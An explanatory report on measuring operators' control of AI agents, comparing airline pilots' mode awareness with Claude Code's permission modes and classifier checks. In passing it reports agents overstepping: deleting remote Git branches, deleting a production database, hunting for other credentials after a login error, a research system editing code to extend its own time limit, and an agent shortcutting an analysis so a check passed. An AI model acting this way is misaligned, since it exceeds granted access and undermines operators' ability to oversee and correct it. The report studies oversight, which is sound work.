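# Measuring how much operators can actually steer and predict AI agents

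## What it means for an operator to control an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer), a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent plans, acts, reads the results and continues, often for many steps before anyone looks. Its operator is the person who directs or supervises it while it works, such as an engineer watching several agents or someone at home using one to shop.

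Agents have latitude in how they carry out a request, and this causes much of the difficulty in controlling them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes a case in which a user asked an OpenAI agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that users hand over discretion along with the task, because the user names a goal and the agent decides what procedure will count as reaching it.

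Agent products commonly come with a stop button, an approval prompt and a chat box. Having these controls doesn't guarantee that an operator can use them to change what the agent does in time to matter, but researchers can test whether the operator can.

### Supervisory control

Engineers worked on this arrangement, which they call supervisory control, long before language models. A person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the task. Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could run remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms with a computer doing part of the job. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

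*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a loose sense. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information by itself, with only "blanket authorization and adjustment from the supervisor". In the loose sense, it only expands an order into detailed steps or condenses data for a display. AI agents fit the strict sense because they can read the result of one command and choose the next without asking. But the two kinds of control can look alike to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer.

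Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six jobs for the supervisor of a machine: planning, giving it commands, monitoring it, discovering that it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from the experience. The workshop report lists five, without discovery as a separate step. The longer list is more useful for AI agents because a person can watch a screen carefully and still miss a failure shown on it.

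The staff analogy needs some care because the semi-autonomous machines of 1984 carried out programmed instructions, while an AI agent has to interpret ordinary sentences and may respond differently to the same sentence on another day. Findings about pilots and plant operators therefore need checking with AI agents before anyone relies on them.

### Nominal override and effective control

The simplest case in the workshop report is an elevator operator who pushes the "door open" button to reverse the closing doors when a passenger is about to step in. Even this requires that the operator sees the passenger, realises that the doors are closing, knows what the button does and has time to act, and that the button works. If any of these conditions is not met, the operator does not control the doors, even though the button is on the panel.

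A nominal override is a stop, approval or takeover control that exists, whether or not anyone can use it effectively. Effective control is the operator's demonstrated ability to bring about intended behaviour and prevent unintended behaviour under realistic conditions. An inspector can confirm a nominal override by looking at the screen, but must watch people try to use it to confirm effective control.

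When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. These controls may all work as described, but Passi and Singh object that a pause button helps only a user who can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. They think products rely on these controls because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has been doing.

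Some overrides fail for simpler reasons. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that malfunctions. Other controls work but are not where the operator needs them. In incidents reviewed in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, people could not stop agents through the interface they used to direct them, and eventually stopped them by physical or administrative means. Agents can also have access to the limits set on them. When the company Sakana AI tested a system that automates research, it set a time limit on experiments, and when runs exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

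Control is harder to judge when stopping an agent would cause serious disruption. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, even if using it halts a whole production line. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how large-scale control might fail, takes a stricter view, noting that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. The stricter view seems the better guide for measurement, because a stop that operators will not use under realistic conditions adds little to effective control, however well it works in tests.

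### The chain, and one deleted set of branches

For an intervention to succeed, the operator has to know the agent's state, predict what it will do, instruct it, notice trouble and correct it. The correction has to take effect in time, and somebody has to undo whatever damage remains. Each later section covers how to measure one or more of these steps.

A small incident shows how control of an agent can fail. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by the AI company Anthropic about its programming agent, describes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project in the version-control system Git. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines, while remote branches sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, built a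 pattern to select among them and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local ones.

Anthropic's account ends with the command, so the following are ways the case could have gone wrong, link by link.

1. Knowing the agent's state. The user may not have realised that the agent had credentials for the shared server, or may have believed it was in a setting where it would ask before deleting anything.
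2. Predicting. A user who knew all about the credentials could still fail to foresee that "old branches" would take in the remote ones. Between two programmers the phrase might have been clear enough.
3. Instructing. "Delete the merged branches on my laptop and leave the server alone" is a better request. It is still only a request. As *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* puts the matter, an agent weighs a typed prohibition against other considerations, whereas a real boundary is one it cannot cross.
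4. Noticing trouble. The first sign was the listing of remote branches. That command changes nothing and looks like ordinary housekeeping, so it could easily scroll past.
5. Correcting. Suppose the user did notice and typed "only the local ones". The agent might finish its current command before reading the message, or drop the remote branches and then return to them later in the run.
6. Taking effect in time. The intervention window is the time between the first sign of trouble and the moment harm can no longer be prevented or undone. If nobody can restore the branches, the window here runs from the listing to the delete, which could be a few seconds.
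7. Undoing. Anthropic classes the action as irreversible. In practice a colleague who still has a copy of a deleted branch can push it back to the server, but somebody has to find out which branches have gone and who has them.

An approval prompt before the delete would have given the user more time to intervene, but it would have helped only if the user read the pattern and worked out which branches it covered. Approval also tends to be interpreted more broadly than the person intended. Anthropic built an automated classifier to stand in for the human approver, and in most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier wrongly accepted this related request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

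The cause of a dangerous action affects which links can help. Anthropic names four causes: an agent oversteps while trying to be useful, makes an honest mistake about what a command will affect, follows hostile instructions planted in a file or web page, or pursues a goal of its own. The branch deletion looks like overstepping or a mistake, and clearer wording might have prevented either. Clearer wording offers much less protection against planted instructions, so the operator then depends on the later links or on limits set beforehand.

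Those limits are also why the chain describes intervention better than it describes control as a whole. If an agent has no permission to delete remote branches, there is no such deletion for the user to notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that effective control need not mean manual approval of every action, and that bounded permissions and tested response procedures can provide some of that control.

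### Three accounts of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what an intervention would do. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and follow through, which someone who is sleep-deprived or whose mind has wandered during a dull shift may be unable to do. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

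The authors also define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so someone whose stop button doesn't work is not an effective overseer and cannot fairly be blamed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on this framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and warn of an "illusion of human control" where people are made responsible for preventing harm without being given the means to do it.

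Sterz and colleagues add self-control and fitting intentions to the chain. In the branch example, every link could be technically sound and the user could still be too bored to look. For measurement, the account's weakness is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave it vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of power and knowledge. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to say how much is enough.

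Passi and Singh distinguish knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention, and treat intervention as dependent on the other three. Separating knowledge from observation is useful because a user can understand an agent's general weaknesses without seeing the current run, or see every line of the run without understanding it. Their evidence comes partly from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off, averaging over each fly and then over the group. It used only one fly. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed, and the team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the steps. The case is good evidence that a correct-looking output can hide a bad procedure, but weaker evidence about timely intervention, because the team examined runs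 after they had ended.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, which most writers conflate. Control is operational and happens before or during a system's operation, as with a programmed limit, a shutdown procedure, or a person who must decide before the system proceeds. Oversight is a matter of policy and governance, or else comes after the event, as with audits and incident reports. The two overlap, since Manheim and Homewood also recognise an "active oversight" in which people watch in real time. But the overlap doesn't undermine their main claim, that any oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to act through. In the branch example, withholding the credentials is control, while a log entry recording the deletion is oversight. An alert would help only if it came early enough for the user to stop the command, and Manheim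 and Homewood list this failure, where harm happens faster than a person can understand and react.

They also suggest coverage × detection × remediation as a rough metric when nothing better exists. In an invented example, a supervisor sees 90% of an agent's harmful actions, recognises 80% of those as harmful and remedies half of the ones they recognise. The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, so nearly two thirds of the harmful actions are not remedied, even though two of the three rates are high. Multiplying the rates works only if each rate after the first is calculated from the cases counted in the previous step.

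The three accounts line up with the chain roughly as follows.

| Link | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the state | Epistemic access | Knowledge, observation | Understanding of the system |
| Predict | Epistemic access | Knowledge | Understanding of the system |
| Instruct | Causal power | Control | Control before operation |
| Notice trouble | Epistemic access, self-control | Observation | Detection |
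| Correct | Causal power, self-control | Intervention | Control during operation |
| In time | Causal power, epistemic access | Timely intervention | Time to harm against reaction time |
| Undo | Causal power | Intervention | Remedial oversight |

All three describe conditions, whereas Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by its result, the reduced likelihood and severity of harm. That is closer to what people care about, but if an agent rarely errs, harm stays low whatever its supervisor does, and counting harms alone would mean crediting the supervisor with the agent's good behaviour. A test of what the supervisor contributes therefore has to include some problems for the supervisor to handle.

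### Steering and predicting

Steerability and operator predictability, two of the quantities in such a test, are easy to confuse. Steerability is how closely and reliably an agent's behaviour changes in the way its operator asks. Passi and Singh use "steering" only for what a user sets up before a run, but steerability also covers changes during the run. Operator predictability is how accurately the operator can predict what the agent will do or where it will fail.

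An operator can predict an agent's behavior without being able to steer it, and the reverse is also possible. An operator who has watched an agent delete remote branches three times against typed instructions can predict fairly well that it will do so again, but has no way to talk it out of it. The prediction is still useful, because the operator can take away the agent's credentials or do the job by hand. Another agent might accept every correction at once, though nobody can guess its first move. That is tolerable for drafting a letter, where the first move does no harm, but bad for deleting files.

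Sheridan and Hennessy similarly divide an operator's trust in a system into how predictable the consequences of an action are and how desirable they are. They also call the ability to predict consequences fundamental to the notion of control. Prediction and control can still differ, because predicting what an agent will do if left alone is a separate skill from predicting how it will respond to a particular instruction. Deliberate steering depends on the second skill, since an operator who cannot foresee the effect of an instruction is choosing words more or less at random. A person may be good at the first and poor at the second, so an experiment that asks people only to guess an agent's next move does not show how well they could direct it.

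## How well pilots track what their automation is doing

For most of a flight, the automation flies the aircraft and the airline pilot is a supervisor in Sheridan's sense. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how well pilots supervise it, and much of their work concerns the first step, knowing what state the automation is in.

### Modes, and why they change without a command

Most of the studies concern the flight management system, a set of computers that can guide an airliner through nearly a whole flight. Pilots type the full plan, including route, altitudes and speeds, on a keyboard with a small screen, and set single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, with knobs and buttons on a separate panel. The autopilot then steers the aircraft and the autothrottle sets the engine power.

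A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine responds to a given input or event. In "vertical navigation" mode, the aircraft follows the altitudes and speeds in the stored plan. In "vertical speed" mode, it climbs or descends at the rate the pilot has set. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing researchers who say a typical airliner has about 25 modes. Short labels on the main instrument screen show pilots which modes are active. These labels are called flight mode annunciations in aviation, and this section calls them "the mode display".

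The same number can mean very different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots use one display to enter either a rate or an angle of descent, so 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees look almost alike. Endsley (2000) lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible mode error, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper than a descent of 3.3 degrees.

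Modes also change without anyone asking for it. Some changes happen when the aircraft reaches a target, such as the switch from climbing to holding at the chosen altitude. Others protect the aircraft. If a pilot has set a climb too steep for the aircraft to keep its speed, the system switches from vertical speed mode to another climb mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply. Automatic protection can also go wrong, as it did before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Outside disturbances can change the mode too. Rosenkrans recounts a 2007 report from a Boeing 737 captain whose aircraft hit another's wake during a turn. The steering mode changed, neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course before a controller corrected them.

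Mode awareness means knowing which mode the automation is in and what that mode will make it do next. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that the risk of surprise is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in understanding how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. They also found that crews mostly discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays. For example, a crew may learn that the descent mode was wrong only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending, which leaves less time to correct the problem.

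### What pilots report about surprises

Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots about their automation. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that it still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand. Sarter and Woods later put the same statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67% said the automation still surprised them and 45% said there were modes and features they didn't understand. Surprise was less common among pilots who had already flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit (42%, compared with 72% of those who had not).

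These figures measure how many pilots have ever been surprised, not how often surprises happen on a flight. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire returned it, so those who had been surprised may be overrepresented.

Sarter and Woods asked pilots for detailed descriptions, and 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Another 38 concerned how the vertical navigation mode calculates its path. In one of these, which involved no malfunction, air traffic control had levelled a flight off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level when it should have begun to descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path.

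In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe found that flight hours, rank and experience with automation did not predict which airline pilots could explain unexpected behaviour by working automation. The captains averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft. The study collected 178 usable questionnaires, in which each pilot was asked to explain three of five events. In the easiest event, an aircraft turned too sharply towards the radio beam marking the runway's centreline and flew through it, which can also happen when flying by hand. For this event, 83% of pilots gave only acceptable explanations. That fell to 21% for the hardest event, a correctly programmed descent that still missed its altitude restrictions.

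Only about 5% of these pilots said they knew little or very little about aircraft automation. A supervisor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they understand the automation, at least for its more complicated functions.

Official reviews have repeatedly raised this problem. In 1996 a team from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged that incidents involving poor awareness of modes and related aircraft states were happening "to an unacceptable extent". In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) notes that the FAA's 2013 report on flight path management again raised concerns about pilots' monitoring. Rosenkrans records that the working group behind that report had said earlier that design and training had improved in major ways, but that incident reports suggested crews still had difficulty with the automation.

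### Testing pilots in a simulator

Surveys can only find gaps that pilots know about. Sarter and Woods therefore built the problems they had found in their survey, and while watching ten crews in training, into a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots flew it individually. Fourteen had experience on the Boeing 737-300, averaging about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did. At quiet moments the experimenters also asked the pilots what the automation would do next, or what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

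The pilots had little trouble with routine tasks. Fewer than six had difficulty changing a route or setting up a holding pattern. They had more trouble with unusual events, one of which illustrates what mode awareness involves.

Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the autothrottle is still driving the throttle levers forward to takeoff power. A pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will advance them again. Sixteen of the 20 left that step out. When the experimenters asked them directly whether they would disconnect it, three of them realised they had missed the step and two were unsure. The other four gave the right procedure at once, though one of them thought disconnecting it was simply standard practice and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

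Other probes went similarly:

- Only five pilots could predict both of the important labels that the mode display would show during the takeoff roll.
- Only five knew when the mode for abandoning a landing would become available.
- With the aircraft locked onto its landing path, seven knew no way of leaving the approach mode, and only three could name all three ways. Sarter and Woods point out that a pilot told to turn away from another aircraft would have no time for failed attempts.
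- When the signal for the descent path failed, its symbols vanished from the instrument in front of the pilot. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the experimenters did not time this precisely.

Some pilots knew the relevant facts but couldn't use them. Three failed to apply what they knew about the autothrottle when asked about the abandoned takeoff, but after the flight they correctly described what it does during takeoff. Others had never noticed the gap in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this".

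Sarter and Woods chose the events because earlier pilots had struggled with them, so 16 out of 20 does not estimate how often pilots go wrong on an ordinary flight. The pilots also answered a question about abandoning a takeoff rather than carrying it out. Two said they would have held the levers back by hand, and others might have done the same if they had felt a lever move under their hand. Sarter and Woods doubt it, because someone who doesn't expect the levers to move is unlikely to guard against it. That seems plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

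In another paper on mode error, published in 1995, Sarter and Woods argue that automation has shifted the mistakes that matter from wrong actions to failures to act. Early work on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, where nothing happens until the user acts. An autopilot can carry out a long sequence by itself, so a pilot who has lost track of its mode can get into trouble by not intervening.

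Sarter and Woods's main example is an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. On that aircraft, choosing a lower altitude usually just sets a new target. But if the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target, the same action starts a descent with the engines at idle, during which altitude limits programmed earlier don't apply. They infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the earlier target and so had no reason to check for a mode change. The crew discovered the change about ten seconds before impact.

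The two researchers then surveyed A320 pilots and ran a full-mission simulation, partly because the A320 had a newer design with more autonomous automation. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also appeared to face more situations in which they could intervene late or not at all, possibly because the systems did more on their own and were more tightly connected.

### Where pilots look

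One explanation is that pilots don't read the mode display. Sarter tested this with Randall Mumaw of Boeing and the psychologist Christopher Wickens in a study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how ten captains and ten first officers, all Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that recorded their eye movements. The experimenters changed clearances along the way and, at three points, put a false label on the mode display without altering how the aircraft flew.

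Sarter reports that the pilots looked at the mode display only 2.5% of the time, with glances averaging 0.40 seconds. They spent far more time on direct readings such as airspeed and altitude. A short label takes little time to read, so the 2.5% is not as bad as it sounds. Over an hour, 2.5% is 90 seconds, or more than 200 glances of that length.

In one study that Sarter reviews, pilots never looked to confirm 40% of mode changes. Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites found that pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appears around each new mode label.

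Even pilots who looked at the mode labels often missed what they meant. Between ten and twelve of the 20 pilots looked at each false label, and with one exception none of them noticed that it made no sense. A genuine mode change gave a similar result. When pilots entered a new cruise altitude, the system switched to a version of vertical navigation that would not begin the descent without an extra step. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman report that four pilots made sure the correct mode was active before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing, and many of those whose aircraft stayed level were surprised. A brighter label might have helped the pilots who never looked, but it would probably have done little for the nine who looked and didn't understand it.

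Jarvis, in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots. With the autopilot on, the flying pilot spent much less time looking at the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level and more time looking at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted in the same direction instead of compensating. Two people watching the same machine may therefore provide much less than two independent checks.

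### What each way of measuring can miss

The researchers behind these studies measured mode awareness in several ways, and the choice of method affects the answer.

With a scenario built around known weak points, like the Los Angeles flight, experimenters can create rare situations and decide beforehand what a well-informed pilot would do. Mumaw and Billman say appropriate control actions may be the "gold standard", because a pilot who does the right thing has usually noticed and understood the problem first. But the pilot who would have disconnected the autothrottle out of habit would have passed a test of actions alone. A pilot may also understand the situation perfectly but respond badly, and so fail the test. Interviews after the flight help separate these cases, although they depend on memory.

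Asking pilots questions during the flight measures their thoughts more directly. The psychologists Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had 18 experienced pilots fly an arrival into New York in a 747-400 simulator. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they asked the pilots from time to time whether they were thinking about the task, planning ahead or thinking about something unrelated. The pilots' minds did wander, and an eye tracker would not have shown it, because a pilot can look at an altimeter while thinking about something else.

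Endsley developed a more formal method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. The experimenter freezes the simulator at random moments, blanks the displays and the outside view, and asks the pilot questions about the current situation. The experimenter then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation, so the score doesn't depend on pilots' opinions of their own awareness. Because the pauses are random, pilots cannot easily prepare for them.

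Sarter and Woods object that a question directs attention, because pilots asked what is controlling the engines will think about the engines. They think the method measures what pilots can call to mind when prompted, which may differ from what would occur to them unprompted. In their own experiment, four pilots mentioned disconnecting the autothrottle unprompted, and a direct question brought the number to seven. Questions can also affect the rest of the flight if a pilot who has just answered one about modes starts checking modes more often. Mumaw and Billman describe a lighter version, in which the experimenter briefly hides the display and asks for one value, or asks the pilot to call out anything unexpected. The interruption is shorter, but the pilot still learns what the experimenter cares about.

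Eye tracking can show, without interrupting the pilot, that the pilot never looked directly at a label. If the pilot did look, it can't show that they read the label. It also misses changes that pilots notice in their peripheral vision.

Surveys reach many more people than eye-tracking studies but rely on self-reports. In a survey of about 275 pilots at one US airline, which Hemant Bhana described in AeroSafety World (2010), 76% said they deliberately checked the mode during at least 86% of manoeuvres such as starting a descent. That is hard to reconcile with the eye-tracking results unless this airline's pilots were unusually careful. The instruction to verify the modes was in bold type in the airline's manual, so some pilots may have reported the rule rather than what they did. Only 20% said they checked as often after an interruption, for which the manual had very little guidance.

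Incident reports describe events on real flights, including some with causes that an experimenter might not think of. One captain told a US reporting system that his first officer had accidentally started a climb by wiping down the autopilot panel. But somebody has to notice an event and choose to report it, so these reports cannot show how often modes change harmlessly without anyone noticing.

### Asiana flight 214

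On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), is unusually useful here because a single automation mode played such a large part in the accident.

The captain was flying a visual approach and the aircraft was too high. To descend, he selected the wrong autopilot mode, and the aircraft began to climb towards an altitude set earlier on the panel. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttle levers back to idle.

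That second action stopped the climb and also switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control airspeed. Cox, who led the operational side of the investigation, explains that designers added this mode as a convenience. On older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the power briefly had to disengage the autothrottle. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, which reported the board's statement, the captain did not know that automatic speed control had ended.

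The crew soon had an accidental chance to restore automatic speed control. Each pilot had a flight director, which shows on the instrument screen where to steer. With the autopilot off, having both directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to its speed-controlling mode. The captain called for the flight director to be off, but the crew ended up with his off and the other pilot's on, and the NTSB found that the two were never off together. Pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and on again, but Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention it.

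At about 500 feet the aircraft sank through the correct descent path. It was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle, which did not meet the criteria for a stable approach. Nobody made the standard callouts at that height. At 90 feet, when the aircraft had slowed to 110 knots, the monitoring pilot said "speed" and then added full power, but it was too late to climb away. Three of the 291 passengers died.

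The captain's beliefs about the autothrottle explain why he might have felt safe leaving the speed alone, but not why none of the crew acted on the airspeed, which was on the display in front of them and could be read without any knowledge of modes. The NTSB's probable cause included the unintended loss of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed, a badly managed descent and a late decision to abandon the landing. The NTSB listed the automation's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as contributing factors that "increased the likelihood of mode error" (quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation). GBH (2014) reported Asiana's argument that the autothrottle should have been designed to keep maintaining the proper speed in HOLD.

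The captain did not know the automation's state, so he could not predict that the speed would keep falling. He also did not know that he had given the autothrottle an instruction. The crew could still have caught the problem by watching the airspeed, but they noticed it only after it was too late to intervene.

### Is "mode awareness" only a label?

In 2004, the human-error researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to this vocabulary, calling terms such as "loss of situation awareness" and "complacency" folk models. They argued that such terms redescribe a failure without breaking it down into observable processes, and are so loose that evidence can hardly count against them. For instance, saying that the Asiana captain lost mode awareness adds little to saying that he didn't know the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed.

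A crew has no way of knowing in advance which piece of information will be critical. Woods and Sarter note that reviewers who know how an accident ended tend to ask how the crew could have missed it.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the terms "situation awareness", "workload" and "trust" in 2008. They pointed to a large body of experiments supporting situation awareness, and argued that it can be measured separately from performance and that problems with each of the three call for different remedies. Sarter and Woods had earlier taken a middle position. They thought the search for a consensus definition of situation awareness was unproductive. They considered the term "just a label" for several mental activities, such as directing attention and simulating what will happen next, and said researchers should study those activities.

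The objection is much stronger against accident reports than against the cockpit experiments. In the Los Angeles study, the experimenters decided what the autothrottle would do at 40 knots before any pilot answered, and the pilots could have answered correctly, so the finding doesn't depend on anything having gone wrong afterwards. The 747 study also provides some of the breakdown that Dekker and Hollnagel wanted, by separating pilots who never looked at the mode display from those who looked but did not act. A single score for "awareness" would hide that difference, which seems a good reason to report the parts separately.

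### Why so few of these errors end in accidents

Despite all this, automated airline flight has become very safe, partly because of automation. Mauro and colleagues note that it has greatly reduced problems from fatigue and made navigation more precise and consistent. Woods and Sarter describe a funnel of evidence in which breakdowns between crew and automation are easy to find in simulators, sometimes occur in ordinary operations without significant consequences, and very rarely contribute to an accident.

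They give two reasons why accidents are rare. First, an accident needs several things to go wrong together, such as tired pilots, an unusual situation and poor coordination. Second, pilots and airlines adapt to awkward automation by avoiding certain modes, passing on warnings and teaching people when to switch it off. So accidents can be rare even when mode awareness is quite poor. The safety margin comes partly from pilots whose employers train and retest them on one type of aircraft, and someone who has just given an AI agent access to an email account has had no such training.

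## Whether operators know what state an AI agent is in

An autopilot's active modes, together with the targets the pilot has set, largely determine what the aircraft does next. The state of an AI agent is spread over more places. It includes:

- the permission mode, which sets what the agent can do without asking
- the tools, files and accounts it can use, and the credentials that open them
- its current plan, along with any instructions waiting in a queue
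- which earlier instructions are still in its context, the text the model works from at each step
- any subagents, which are further agents it has started to do parts of the job.

Operators can see some of an agent's state on a screen and have to infer the rest. Access is especially hard to track because it can grow during a run. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens. A credential can also grant more access than its owner realizes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an agent that used a token issued for managing web domains. The token also gave it control over the company's live systems, and the agent deleted the production database.

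### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful example because the company documents its modes in detail. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes.

| Mode | What runs without asking the operator |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading and editing files, and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that a classifier approves |
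| Auto | Nearly everything, with a classifier checking the riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without the safety checks |

A status bar shows the active mode, much like the mode display in a cockpit. Several details also resemble those that misled pilots. For example, Shift+Tab normally switches to the next mode, and pressing it during planning leaves plan mode. But once the agent has presented its plan and is waiting for an answer, Shift+Tab approves the plan, and the agent starts editing.

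Modes also change as a side effect of other events. Approving a plan switches the session to another mode, which can be auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts come back. Approving the action in the prompt resumes auto mode.

Mode names can also mislead. In the settings file, "default" means Manual, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, ordinary terminal sessions start in auto mode. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but Claude Code doesn't enforce that block in terminal sessions where bypass mode is available. It still instructs the model not to edit, but if the model tries anyway, the edit goes through without a permission prompt.

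Users probably find it hardest to remember what happens to the allow rules they write, which let matching commands run without a prompt. Someone tired of approval prompts in Manual mode might allow every Python command. When the session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops broad rules like this one because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows a single test command, and restores the broad ones when the session leaves auto mode.

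Suppose this user becomes uneasy about a run in auto mode and switches to Manual to get more checks. Most actions now need approval, but the old rule applies again, so a Python script that the classifier would have reviewed in auto mode runs with neither a review nor a prompt. Dropping the rules in auto mode is a sensible safety measure, but a user who knew only the name of the current mode would wrongly expect a prompt before that script ran.

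Users can also set limits in conversation. If the user types "don't push" (meaning don't send changes to the shared server), the classifier blocks pushes even where its usual rules allow them. But it rereads the conversation each time to find the limit, and in a long session Claude Code condenses older messages to save space. If condensing removes the user's message, the limit can be lost. The user remembers giving the instruction and has no obvious reason to check whether it still applies. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

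Operators can also misjudge which permission mode a subagent is in. A user can specify a mode in the subagent's definition, but in auto mode Claude Code ignores it and applies the same checks as in the main session.

### How far the cockpit comparison holds

AI agents have fewer permission modes than an airliner has cockpit modes, but the two are similar enough that aviation's lessons about side effects and ambiguous inputs apply directly. A pilot who knows that vertical speed mode is active, and what rate is set, knows what the aircraft will do, but a user who knows that auto mode is on knows only what the agent may do without asking and almost nothing about which command it will choose. Mode awareness in aviation covers both what the system may do and what it will do, while researchers studying agents have to ask about each separately.

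Documentation helps operators of AI agents less than it helps pilots, partly because it goes out of date quickly. In the earlier copy of Anthropic's documentation, sessions on Enterprise plans started in Manual mode; in the later copy, they start in auto. A user who knew the old default could be wrong about it a month later without having changed any settings. Airlines also receive software changes, but they retrain their pilots. And documentation can't specify how a language model will interpret a particular sentence, so even someone who understood all of it would know only part of the agent's logic.

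The gaps in trained airline pilots' knowledge suggest that experience and confidence are poor evidence of understanding, and nothing about AI agents gives a reason to think otherwise. It is less safe to conclude that ordinary users, who lack such training, must know far less about their agents. That may be true on average, but a person whose agent can reach only one folder has much less to know than a pilot does.

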